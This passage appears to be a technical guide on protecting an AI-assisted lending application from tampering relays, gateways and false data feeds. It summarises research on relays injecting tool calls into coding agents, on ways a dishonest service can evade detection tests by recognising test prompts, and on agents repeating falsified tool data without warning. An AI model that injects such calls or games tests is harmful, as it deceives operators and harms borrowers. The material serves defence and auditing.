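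In a simple test, attackers who knew how the gate worked got past it in 100% of samples, either by using an approved domain or by running a script they had already placed on the machine. The gate is still worth using against careless attackers because it takes little effort, and the operators of most relays caught injecting code in the field study had no need to be careful.

The problem with anomaly screening is false alarms. If the same rates applied to the lender's 2,000 daily actions and an attacker had changed 40 of them, screening would flag about 36 of the 40 and about 131 of the 1,960 genuine ones. Roughly four in five alarms would be false, and on a day without an attack, all of them would be. The researchers tried a stricter setting with a 1% false-alarm rate, but it caught only 43.5% of the replaced commands and almost none of the replaced package names.

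*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports much weaker results for a similar gate. The gate's list of approved domains and packages stopped only 31% to 44% of altered tool calls, depending on how the relay disguised them. The choice of attacks probably explains much of the difference. Liu and colleagues tested commands and package names that their gate was designed to check. The later study used 400 samples of 34 kinds, and 123 of the samples created or edited files. An edit that adds a security flaw may not mention any domain or package. A gate built for programming commands would also miss the lender's wrong interest rate, which doesn't mention a domain or package either.

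The study also tested having a second model review the calls, with each reviewer connected directly to its provider so that the relay couldn't change the verdicts. The reviewers stopped between 39% and 64% of the altered calls. The coding agents' built-in permission modes stopped none. Some relied on reviews that passed through the same relay. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to allow only reading, but it enforces this through instructions to the model, and those instructions don't affect a tool call that the relay adds afterwards.

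Blocking more attacks often meant blocking more legitimate work. Between 30% and 44% of the calls the approved list blocked were harmless. For the reviewers, the share ranged from 9% to 53%, depending mainly on the model. The reviewers never inspected calls that edited an existing file, because those calls didn't trigger a review.

The append-only log helps investigators only after an incident. Liu and colleagues recorded the request, the reply, the relay's address and a hash of the raw reply, in about 1.26 KB per entry. At that size, the lender's 2,000 daily calls would need about 2.5 MB a day, although real loan files would take more space.

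One common way to protect such a log is to calculate each entry's hash from both its own text and the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ + entry *n*)

Changing an old entry then changes every hash after it. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the lender should regularly copy the latest hash to a machine that the application and gateway can't reach. The application, not the gateway, should write the log, and it should remove passwords and keys from each entry first so that intruders can't steal them from the log.

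## Testing whether a model service still answers as it should

A gate can recalculate the interest rate on every loan, but no simple rule can detect whether the model overlooked a debt in the middle of a loan file. The lender can check that kind of work by sending the model test files for which the lender already knows the correct answers. It can also compare many replies statistically, which may show that a gateway or relay has switched to a different model.

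### Control questions

For a control question, the lender might write a loan file for an invented applicant with three debts, send it through the application as usual, and have a short program check that the reply lists all three.

Suppose an attacker alters a share *p* of all replies at random, and every alteration produces a wrong answer. The chance that *n* control questions catch at least one is

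1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the attacker alters 2% of replies, 150 questions have a 1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95% chance of catching at least one altered reply. Those questions would add 7.5% to the lender's 2,000 daily calls. Rarer alterations need more questions, roughly 3/*p* for the same 95% chance, where *p* is the share of replies altered. The lender would need about 375 questions if 0.8% of replies were altered and 3,000 if 0.1% were. Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests at first. The lender can spread the questions over several weeks, but this gives the attacker more time to work.

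The formula assumes that the attacker is as likely to alter a test file as a real one. If the attacker alters only real loan files, control questions won't detect it, however many the lender sends. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest provider could evade tests in this way. The provider compares each request with known test prompts, sends any match to the genuine model, and answers everything else with a cheaper one. Public benchmark questions and questions such as "What model are you?" are easy to recognise.

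Control questions therefore have to resemble live traffic:

- Each question should be a new file, because an attacker can recognise a repeated one.
- The files should go through the live application, with its usual key, prompt and tools, at random times between real files. A short test from a new account would miss a relay that waits before it acts, like one that Liu and colleagues caught.
- The files should have the same mix of loan types and amounts as real ones. Suppose loans above $1 million make up 4% of files, and an attacker alters half of those and nothing else. If every test file is for $400,000, the lender will never catch the attacker. If 4% of the test files are above $1 million, 150 files again have a 95% chance.
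- Nothing in the request should mark the file as a test. The application needs a list of test files so that it doesn't create real loans from them, and the lender should keep that list where the gateway can't read it.

A good imitation may still fail, for example if the attacker can look up whether the applicant exists. The lender can avoid this problem by choosing what to check after the replies have arrived. At the end of the day, it resends a random 150 of its 2,000 real files directly to the provider. If an attacker on the gateway has altered 40 replies, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one. Two honest replies will differ in wording, so the lender should compare only facts that ought to be the same, such as the list of debts. This check can't reveal a false lending policy stored with the provider, because both requests would use it. To detect that, the lender could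 use a control question whose answer depends on the policy.

The model's own mistakes make tampering harder to detect. If it misses a debt in 1% of files, a daily test of 150 questions will produce an average of 1.5 wrong answers without any tampering. An attacker who alters 2% of replies raises that average to about 4.5. An alarm set at five wrong answers would go off by chance on about 2% of days, but would catch this attacker on fewer than half of days. The lender should therefore choose questions the model almost never gets wrong.

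### What statistical tests compare

Researchers designed most statistical tests of model services to catch a company that sells access to an expensive model but secretly runs a cheaper one. The substitute may be a different model or a quantised version of the advertised one, with its numbers stored less precisely to save money.

Asking the model what it is doesn't work. When Cai and colleagues added an instruction telling several models that they were Llama, the models' answers about their identity became much less reliable. Models correctly answered questions about their size or precision less than 5% of the time.

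A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one odd reply proves little. A statistical test compares many replies from the suspect service with many from a trusted reference. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same model. A test at the 5% level flags the service when the *p*-value is 5% or less, so it also flags about 5% of unchanged services. The test's power is its chance of flagging a service that has changed.

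The lender can check whether its gateway passes on the official model by comparing replies through the gateway with replies from the official API. This comparison won't reveal a change the provider makes to the model, because both sets of replies change together. To detect that kind of change, the lender needs to compare current replies with replies saved earlier from the same service.

### Comparing whole replies

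The best-known method is model equality testing. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used it roughly as follows:

1. Choose 25 prompts and collect about ten replies to each from both the service and the reference, using the same settings.
2. Compare replies to the same prompt in pairs, counting the positions where both have the same token.
3. Calculate the distance between the two groups: distance = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the service − 2 × average similarity between them.
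4. Work out how large a distance chance would produce, for example by shuffling the replies between the two groups many times. Flag the service if the real distance is larger than 95% of these.

Suppose any two replies share 12 tokens on average, whether they come from the same group or different groups. The distance is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If replies from different groups share only 9 tokens on average, while replies from the same group still share 12, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

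The test needs only the text of the replies, but it assumes that the service and the reference model use the same settings, including temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. With ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models with a hidden watermark. It nearly always told completely different models apart, but its power fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had published.

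*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three relays. At one of them, the replies sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on both mathematics and science questions. According to the study, a pass doesn't certify a relay, because the test covers only the replies examined.

Equality testing also loses power quickly when only some replies come from another model. The test uses a squared distance, so if 10% of replies come from a substitute, the result is 0.1² = 1% of what it would be if all of them did. Detecting the substitute then takes roughly 100 times as many replies.

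### Ranking one reply among a hundred

Sending the same prompt ten times is unusual behaviour that a dishonest service could recognise. The test by Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, sends each prompt only once. It uses 100 prompts taken from real conversations, and the tester needs a trusted copy of the model. For each prompt, the tester does the following:

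1. Request one reply from the service and generate 100 replies with the trusted copy.
2. Score every reply by how far down the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens its words tend to fall.
3. Find where the service's reply ranks among the 100 others.

If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to have any rank, so the 100 ranks should be evenly spread. If they bunch together, the service is probably running something else.

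Zhu and colleagues varied the share of replies that came from a substitute, from 0% to 100%, and averaged the test's power to detect the substitution. The average power was 0.86 to 0.90 when the service added hidden instructions to bypass the model's safety training, 0.39 to 0.64 for heavily quantised (4-bit) versions of three models, and only about 0.05 for milder 8-bit versions of two of them.

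The rank test was less likely to flag harmless formatting differences. One service left out the space at the start of each reply, and equality testing flagged it in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, equality testing flagged it in 21% of trials. The rank test flagged it in 19% of trials without that correction.

The test needs a trusted copy of the model, so it works only for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Zhu and colleagues also did not try it against an attacker who knows how it works.

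### A test for closed models

The lender rents a closed model, so its only trusted reference is the official API. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this case. The test uses five very simple prompts that ask the model to choose from a fixed set, such as letters, numbers or colours. Each model chooses some options more often than others, and these options differ between models.

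The tester sends each prompt 50 times, which makes 250 requests, and compares the answers with 1,000 stored official answers per prompt. Each prompt gives its own *p*-value. The test combines them by averaging

tan(π × (0.5 − *p*))

over the five prompts. A *p*-value of 0.5 contributes nothing to the average, while 0.001 contributes about 318. If one prompt gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined *p*-value is about 0.005, so four uninformative prompts don't hide one clear difference.

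The test was right more than 99.5% of the time for the four models that Miao and colleagues examined most closely. Each test cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and collecting the stored official answers cost at most $0.96.

These results apply to a relay that replaces the model for every request. An attacker could easily spot 50 identical requests for a random choice and send them to the genuine model. The test also flagged some services that ran the right model with different settings.

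### Detecting change with a few tokens

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) compares a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. It uses prompts for which the model gives two first tokens almost equal probability. At temperature zero, a model normally returns the same first token each time a prompt is repeated. With these prompts, tiny differences in the calculation make it switch between the two tokens, but even a small change to the model usually makes it return only one of them.

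The tester finds such prompts by sending many very short candidates three times each at temperature zero and keeping five that give more than one answer. The tester then records 50 replies to each of the five as a baseline and sends each prompt three times at every later check.

If two tokens are equally likely, three replies will all be the same by chance 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time. One prompt is therefore weak evidence, but the chance that all five prompts each give three identical replies is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

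Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 a year per service.

The researchers chose cheap services and found suitable prompts on 78% of the 131 they searched. Two others hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't observe the first token. The method also doesn't show whether the original baseline was sound. If an attacker already controls the gateway when the lender records the baseline, the altered service will look normal.

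### Allowing for honest differences

Honest companies run the same model with different temperatures, instructions and penalties for repeated words. A test that treats all of these as fraud will raise many false alarms. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate such differences, which affect every reply, from partial substitution, which makes only some replies unusual. The method needs a trusted copy of an open-weight model and works as follows:

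1. Send 200 ordinary prompts and collect one reply to each.
2. Use the trusted copy to calculate how surprising each reply is. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the reply's score is *z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.
3. Find the one temperature that brings the sum of all 200 scores closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of the service's settings.
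4. Count the replies that still score above 3, and flag the service if there are too many.

The researchers set the limit by running the same procedure on replies from the trusted copy under 16 to 19 configurations. The limit was between five and eight replies in 200. A test took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor and cost less than $0.16 in API charges.

The test's false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 on 26 honest services. In simulations where 10% of replies came from a substitute model, its power, or chance of detecting the substitution, was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the equality and rank tests had no power at that level with 200 requests. This comparison comes from the developers of the test that performed better.

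In all three poor results, Qwen3.6-27B had replaced its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. In one, the test almost never detected the substitution, even at 25%. API-TAIL also flagged three honest services. One adds its own instructions, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of tests with short replies and 99% with longer ones. The other two ran 4-bit versions and ignored the temperature setting, and API-TAIL flagged them in about 35% of tests with longer replies. None of the three had switched to another model, though a customer might still want to know about them.

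### Another model, a changed model or an edited reply

| Test | What the tester needs | Another model | A changed version of the same model | An edited reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control questions | Known answers | Only if it gives wrong answers | Only if it gives wrong answers | Yes, if the edit affects the tested answer and the attacker can't recognise the question |
| Model equality testing | Trusted or earlier replies | Usually, if it writes every reply | Often, but small changes can escape | Sometimes, if edits are common |
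| Rank-based test | A trusted copy | Usually | 4-bit versions sometimes, 8-bit versions rarely | Not tested |
| Short-choice test | Official replies | Usually, if it writes every reply | Possibly, since changed settings can trigger it | Not if the edits affect only live work |
| Change detection | Earlier replies, temperature zero and a visible first token | If the switch came after the baseline | Usually, even after small changes | Not if the edits affect only live work |
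| API-TAIL | A trusted copy | Usually, even at 10% of replies | Not if it is too similar | Probably not if edits are rare |

The last column matters most to the lender. An attacker who changes an amount in a genuine reply leaves almost all of the model's wording intact, so a test of whether the model wrote the text may miss the change.

Luo and colleagues tried equality testing on their experimental relay, which changed one field in the reply and then had the same model reword the rest. The test flagged 54.2% of these runs. It flagged 90.0% of runs in which the relay used a cruder attack that altered the request on its way to the model.

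In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the test flagged the reworded replies in many of the runs, whereas it should flag an honest service only about 5% of the time at the significance level they used. Their result therefore doesn't support their claim that the reworded replies are statistically indistinguishable from honest ones. The lender can't count on similar results, because if an attacker edits only 2% of replies, the squared distance falls to 0.02² = 0.04% of what it would be if they edited every reply. API-TAIL would also work poorly, because even if every edited reply looked unusual, there would be only four in 200.

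An attacker can also hide a change of model. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) examines relays that switch models in the middle of a conversation. A test that gave the official model the same conversation history detected the switch 81% of the time for closed models. According to the paper, its findings could also help relays escape detection by switching later and keeping the original model's text in the history. This matters less for the lender, which sends one request per file, than for coding agents and other applications with long conversations.

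### Twenty relays tested twice

*What the Middleman Delivers* tested 20 real relays against the official APIs. The relays offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and ten charged the same or more. The first round of tests ran from October 2 to 9, 2026, and the second ran on October 20.

They asked each model 25 questions, five times each, choosing questions that the official model usually answered correctly but cheaper models often got wrong. In the first round, seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten gave noticeably different results from the official API for at least one model. The difference between the two groups could still be chance (*p* = 0.07). The worst two relays answered 41% and 42% of the Opus questions correctly, compared with at least 99% for the official API.

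Different results don't prove that a relay used another model. In the second round, one relay refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, while the official API refused one. The difference in their results disappeared when the researchers left out refusals. Another relay appeared to add instructions meant for a coding tool.

A third relay matched the official Astra in the first round but scored 25 percentage points lower in the second. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes replied that the prize had not yet been awarded. This is consistent with some requests going to an older model.

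Results changed between rounds for other relays too. Of the 35 combinations of relay and model that the researchers tested twice, nine were flagged both times, five only in the first round and two only in the second. A single test is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to trust or drop a relay.

A pass is also weak evidence. The researchers mixed official replies with replies from cheaper models and recorded how often their test noticed:

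| Official model | Substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

A relay could have answered a quarter of its Astra requests with Luna and nearly always passed the test. Luna's knowledge extends to a later date than Astra's, so questions about recent events don't distinguish them. Real detection rates may be even lower, because the researchers used the same replies from the cheaper models to choose the questions and to run these simulations.

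The researchers also looked for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses in 3,332 replies to requests for code and setup instructions, and confirmed no injected content. If the replies were independent, the true rate of confirmed injections for such requests would probably be below 0.09%.

This result is consistent with that of Liu and colleagues, who caught 9 of 428 relays injecting code. If the same 2.1% of relays in this group injected code, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about 65% of the time. The two studies also selected relays differently. The newer one required an English website and payment by card or PayPal, which probably excluded much of the grey market. It would also have missed relays that inject code only when a request contains secrets, a conversation runs long or the client runs the returned commands, because it tested none of these conditions.

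**Disabled tools.** In the first round, four relays returned tool calls although the requests had disabled tools. One relay sent 24 of the 30 calls. All 30 named a harmless placeholder tool, and the researchers executed none of them. The official APIs never did this, and the problem did not recur in the second round. The relays may have changed the requests or replies, or a service further along may have ignored the setting. An application that runs any well-formed tool call would have run these, so applications should reject calls to tools they have disabled.

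In the second round, the researchers sent the same requests to the relays and the official APIs and compared the input token counts. Five relays reported about 4,200 to 60,000 more tokens than the official APIs. One short question to Astra counted as 36 tokens on the official API but 4,416 at two of the relays. The relays may have added hidden instructions or inflated the count. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of the five, and it had charged for the extra tokens.

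The lender can make the same comparison with little extra work, because replies normally include a token count. If a control file uses 9,000 input tokens when sent directly and 13,000 through the gateway, something has probably added text. A normal count is less informative, because an attacker on the gateway can change the number.

### A testing schedule

Suppose the lender runs 20 independent tests a day across several models and routes, each at the 5% significance level. Even if nothing is wrong, it should expect an average of 20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm a day, and at least one on 64% of days, so staff would soon stop investigating alarms.

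The lender could use a stricter level of 0.25%, which would reduce false alarms to about one every 20 days. It could also repeat each flagged test with fresh replies and investigate only if both tests raise a flag. That gives the same false-alarm rate, since 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, but it reduces power. With this repeat, a test with 77% power would catch a real problem on about 60% of days. If the problem lasted and each day's test were independent, the lender would have about a 94% chance of catching it within three days.

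If a harmless difference persists, such as a missing space or a new setting, every repeat of the test will flag it until the lender collects new reference replies. The lender should find the cause before collecting them, or it might save replies from a compromised gateway as the new reference.

A modest schedule for the lender might look like this:

| When | Test | Requests | Likely false alarms |
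|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout each day | Control files through the live application | 150 | About one a week if the model gets 0.1% of them wrong |
| At the end of each day | Random real files sent again directly to the provider, comparing facts and input tokens | 150 | Depends on how often two honest replies disagree |
| Daily, if the model allows it | Change detection with five near-tied prompts | 15 | Few, if the lender waits for a change to last several days |
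| Weekly, and after any gateway change | Short-choice test against the official API | 250 | Two or three a year from the weekly tests at the 5% level |

The lender should respond differently to each kind of alarm. A control file tests the same work the service does on real loans, so if the service gets one wrong, the lender should hold similar files while it investigates. A flag from the weekly test shows only that two sets of replies differ, so the lender can repeat the test the same day before it stops any loans.

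## Checking legal and financial data against other sources

A model that works correctly can still draft a loan with the wrong rate if it receives bad data. If the financial API returns a benchmark rate of 4.25% instead of 4.00%, the model will normally add the lender's 2.00-point margin correctly and write terms at 6.25% instead of 6.00%. Testing the model won't reveal this error, so the lender has to check the data, preferably before it reaches the model.

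### How a false field becomes a confident answer

A data service usually returns named fields, such as a rate, a date and a currency. The application puts these in the model's prompt, and the model turns them into sentences. A borrower who asks about their loan might read "Your rate reflects today's benchmark of 4.25%". The borrower never sees the original field and can't tell from the sentence whether anyone checked the figure.

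Zhao, Khazanchi and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models*, tested how often this happens by altering replies from a weather service, Wikipedia's API and a news service before they reached GPT-3.5 Turbo or Gemini. They deleted a piece of information, inserted false words alongside the original, or substituted false information for the original, for example changing a location to Sydney or a year to 1937.

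| Altered data | Model | Deletion worked | Insertion worked | Substituted value appeared in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather: temperature | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 60% | 90% |
| Weather: temperature | Gemini | 100% | 73% | 91% |
| Wikipedia: dates | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71% | 30% | 63% |
| Wikipedia: dates | Gemini | 56% | 34% | 56% |
| News: people, organisations and places | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92% | 12% | 76% |
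| News: people, organisations and places | Gemini | 81% | 8% | 58% |

The last column differs from the study's headline score for substitution, which is the harmonic mean of how often the true value disappeared from the answer (*D*) and how often the false one appeared (*I*), or 2*DI*/(*D* + *I*). For Gemini on news, *D* was 88.73% and the score was 69.96%, but a reader would have seen the false name in only 57.75% of cases (*I*).

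Both models are long out of date, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but the failures are still informative. When the researchers changed a text to put midlife crises between the ages of 1 and 60, the model still answered 40 to 60. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models tend to resist extremely unreasonable changes. They may not resist a plausible one, such as a benchmark rate that is 0.25 points too high.

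### Whether newer models notice

Newer models still often repeat false data. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models web search results containing a false answer. The models used the false answer 68.0% of the time on average when it was plausible, such as the name of a former German chancellor in place of the current one, and still used it 12.6% of the time when it was absurd, such as "11" as the chancellor's name.

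Four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) did only slightly better. On a set of 90 questions, they repeated the plausible false answer in 49% to 59% of the cases where they received it. They still repeated it 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

Knowing the true answer gives a model some protection. In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) put a false statement in front of questions that models had already answered correctly from memory. GPT-4o, the strongest of the seven models, got 75% to 93% right. This attack altered the user's question, not a data service's reply. Models don't have this protection for new data, such as a benchmark rate published this morning, because they can't have memorized it. Yang and colleagues found that models accepted false answers more often for facts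 that change quickly.

Small changes are probably the hardest to notice. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave agents either an explicit error or a wrong value in the usual format. The agents treated the explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and the wrong value in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% overstates their ability to spot bad data. The altered numbers were off by 20% to 60%, while a change from 4.00 to 4.25 is only 6.25%.

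The lender can't count on a warning from the model either. Across the search and calculation tests, Yang and colleagues found that only 4.2% of answers containing false data warned the user. In the calculation tests, when two Qwen models gave the false number, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of runs and included the correct number in 64% to 73%. An operator could search a model's reasoning for mentions of a conflict, but OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of it through their APIs.

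Prompt instructions to check results can help a little. Telling six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced their use of false numbers in calculations from 40.2% to 30.4%, and their use of false search results from 75.4% to 70.0%. In Kraishan's tests, however, a line asking the agent to check each result made no measurable difference.

Prompt instructions work better when the data is missing altogether. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested models with tools that returned nothing usable. In 14.10% of responses, the model stated an unsupported value or invented a reason for declining. Requiring the model to begin its response with a retrieval status of OK or FAILED cut this to 0.87%. The lender should add this requirement to its prompt, and its code can also stop the file when a required field is empty.

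### Small changes in legal data

One word or date can reverse a legal answer. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example from German tenancy law. In February 2025, a tenant objects by email to the termination of a lease. The law required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since January 1, 2025. If a legal API returned the old wording as current, a model would probably tell the tenant, wrongly, that the objection is invalid.

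Three kinds of change could affect the lender:

| Change in the legal data | Possible effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A repealed provision appears as in force | The loan relies on a rule that no longer applies | Find the provision in the official text by its number, and compare its start and end dates with the date of the loan |
| A 14-day deadline becomes 7 days | The borrower loses a week in which to withdraw | Compare the full wording with the official version |
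| A later court ruling is missing | The lender relies on a decision that another court has overturned | Search a second service and the court's own records by case number |

A missing ruling is the hardest alteration to catch, because an empty list of later decisions looks the same whether none exist or someone has removed them. Lawyers usually check for later rulings with a citator, a commercial service that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) notes that these services employ teams of legal editors but can still make mistakes.

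The lender should look up each provision by its exact number and version date, and each ruling by its court, date and case number. A search for similar text isn't enough. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) points out that a correct answer may depend on whether a provision was valid on a particular date and on which legislative event produced its wording.

Legal questions often depend on the law at an earlier date. If a borrower disputes a loan from 2023, for example, the lender may need the law as it stood then. Prior and colleagues tested models on 312 such questions about German statutes. The models did substantially better when the software extracted the date of the facts and retrieved only the versions in force on that date. Ordinary web search was less reliable and tended to favour newer law.

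An official copy may be hard to get. Germany has no public, authoritative, machine-readable database of its past consolidated statutes, so Prior and colleagues used a private website. The lender might have to read the amending acts in the official gazette, which is manageable if the lender's 2,000 daily files cite the same 60 provisions. A lawyer can approve the text of each provision once. The lender can then save a hash of that text and check by hand only when the API's text, dates or status change. The lawyer also has to watch for new amendments, because an API that has stopped updating will keep matching the saved copy.

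### When a false status switches off a check

The lender could ask a second model whether each cited provision is still current. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this kind of check on internet standards, which newer standards often replace. Each model received an answer that cited one standard, along with the title, date and abstract of both that standard and a newer one. Some tests also included a line from a record of replacements.

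When the record was correct, the models caught nearly every outdated citation, as a simple lookup would have. The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as in force.

| Model | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone | Caught with the false "in force" line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
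| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The false line made every model worse at a task it could partly do without help. When warned that the record was incomplete, the first three models again caught most of the cases the false line had made them miss. But the warning also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated without replacing.

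These results may not carry over to statutes, which are longer and change in more complicated ways, but they suggest a simple precaution. The lender can have the model compare the texts before giving it the status the legal API returned for the provision, then check in code whether the model's answer matches that status. If they differ, a lawyer should look at the provision.

A person can also miss false legal material. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. No attacker was involved, and looking up the decisions could have shown that they didn't exist. The lender's reviewers should therefore open the official source themselves, not just check the model's summary for anything odd.

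### Wrong prices

False financial data can cause large losses within minutes. In June 2019, a data service accidentally sent Synthetix, a cryptocurrency trading platform, a price for the Korean won that was about 1,000 times its true value. A trading bot made a paper profit of more than $1 billion in under an hour, and its owner later agreed to reverse the trades. A simple limit on how far a currency could move in an hour would have stopped these trades.

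According to a complaint by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, in October 2022 a trader deliberately drove up the price of a little-traded token by buying large amounts on three exchanges that supplied its price to the trading platform Mango Markets. The price rose sharply, and the trader used the inflated holdings to withdraw more than $110 million. Comparing prices across the three exchanges would not have revealed the manipulation, because the trader had moved the price on all of them.

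Neither case involved a language model, but a model might not have been any more careful. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave an AI trading agent false prices in a simulation, showing Apple falling 60% and Microsoft 61% in a day. The agent treated the drop as a discount and spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day, the false prices showed a recovery, and the agent sold everything.

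Large errors like these are the easiest to block. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found that a small change to the numbers was enough to cause losses that looked like ordinary market noise. The lender's 0.25-point error is a small change of this kind.

### Five checks, in order

The lender can run the cheapest checks first and hold the file as soon as one fails:

1. **Format.** Confirm that the rate is a number, with the expected units and currency. One source may write 4.00% as 4.00 and another as 0.04, so the application should convert them before comparing anything.
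2. **Plausible range.** Reject rates below 0% or above 10%, for example, and hold any rate that has moved more than 0.50 points since yesterday. These limits catch a misplaced decimal point but not 4.25%.
3. **Age.** Confirm that the rate is for the right day. An attacker who changes the rate can change its date too, so the lender should also keep its own calendar. If the benchmark changes only after scheduled announcements, a change on any other day needs a person's attention.
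4. **Agreement with a second source.** Compare the rate with the one on the website of the organisation that publishes it. This is the first check likely to catch 4.25% on an announcement day.
5. **Agreement with the operator's own history.** Compare the rate with those in the lender's other files.

All files processed at the same time should have the same benchmark rate. If the rate really changes at noon, the day's files switch once, from the old rate to the new one. If an attacker alters 40 scattered files, the rate switches back and forth up to 80 times. A program that counts the switches could raise an alarm at the second one, after very few bad loans. An attacker who alters every file from noon onwards causes only one switch, just as a real change would, so the lender still needs the second source.

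The history must come from records that the data service can't change. In another *TradeTrap* test, researchers falsely told an agent that it still held a share it had already sold. The agent kept selling, which the simulation allowed, and lost about 61% of its money. A separate file held the correct list of trades throughout, but the agent didn't check it.

The lender can also check fewer rates. It now requests the benchmark 2,000 times a day, once for each file. It could instead fetch the rate each morning and after any announcement, run all five checks each time, and use the stored rate for every file. It would then have to protect the stored rate as carefully as its lending policy, because a single change to it would affect every loan.

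### How many sources it takes to outvote a bad one

If two sources disagree, the lender can't tell from them alone which is right, but with three it can take the median, or middle value. If the sources report 4.00%, 4.00% and 4.25%, the median is 4.00%. The average would be about 4.08%, which would add around $333 a year to the interest on a $400,000 loan. One bad source can shift the average by any amount, but the median always stays within the range of the two good ones.

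Outvoting *f* bad sources takes 2*f* + 1 sources in total, so three sources protect against one bad source and five protect against two. At least *f* + 1 of the sources are then good, which is a majority. If the good sources all report the same rate, that rate is the median, whatever the others report. With only 2*f* sources, *f* bad ones that agree with each other can force a tie.

The lender needs more sources if it can't wait for all of them to answer. Suppose it has *n* sources and up to *f* may be bad. A bad source might send a false rate or no rate at all, so the lender has to be ready to decide after *n* − *f* answers. The *f* missing answers might come from good sources that are merely slow, in which case all *f* bad sources are among those that replied. The good answers must still outnumber the bad ones:

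(*n* − *f*) − *f* > *f*, so *n* > 3*f*

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 3*f* + 1. To tolerate one bad source, the lender needs four sources and can decide after hearing from three. Lamport and colleagues' result for unsigned messages gives the same minimum.

The lender can usually avoid paying for the fourth source, because it can hold a loan file until the other three respond. A trading system that must act within a second may not be able to wait.

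Voting also works poorly when honest sources differ. Two currency services may give slightly different rates because they collect prices at different moments. The lender can measure the usual difference over a few months and investigate anything larger, but an attacker can still make smaller changes without being noticed. Sources should agree exactly on a published benchmark, so the lender can investigate any difference.

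### Sources that fail together

All of these numbers depend on at most *f* sources being bad at the same time, which is much less likely if the sources share a supplier. Suppose two sources are each wrong on 1% of days. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of days, or about once in 27 years. If half of each source's errors come from a shared cause, both are wrong on about 0.5% of days, or once every 200 days.

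A third source may not help much:

| Sources, each wrong on 1% of days | At least half wrong for two sources, or a majority for three | How often |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% of days | Every 100 days |
| Three, all independent | 0.03% of days | About every 9 years |
| Three, two of which share half their errors | 0.51% of days | About every 195 days |

The middle column shows how often the median could be wrong. In the last row, the lender pays for two more sources and only halves the number of bad days.

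Before buying another feed, the lender should ask each supplier where its data comes from, because two companies may resell the same feed under different names. The lender should also compare past errors, since sources that went wrong on the same days probably depend on something in common.

The lender's own systems can also be a shared cause of error. If all three requests pass through one gateway, an intruder there can change every answer, so at least one request should bypass it. The lender should also ensure that no single stolen key can change the records behind more than one source.

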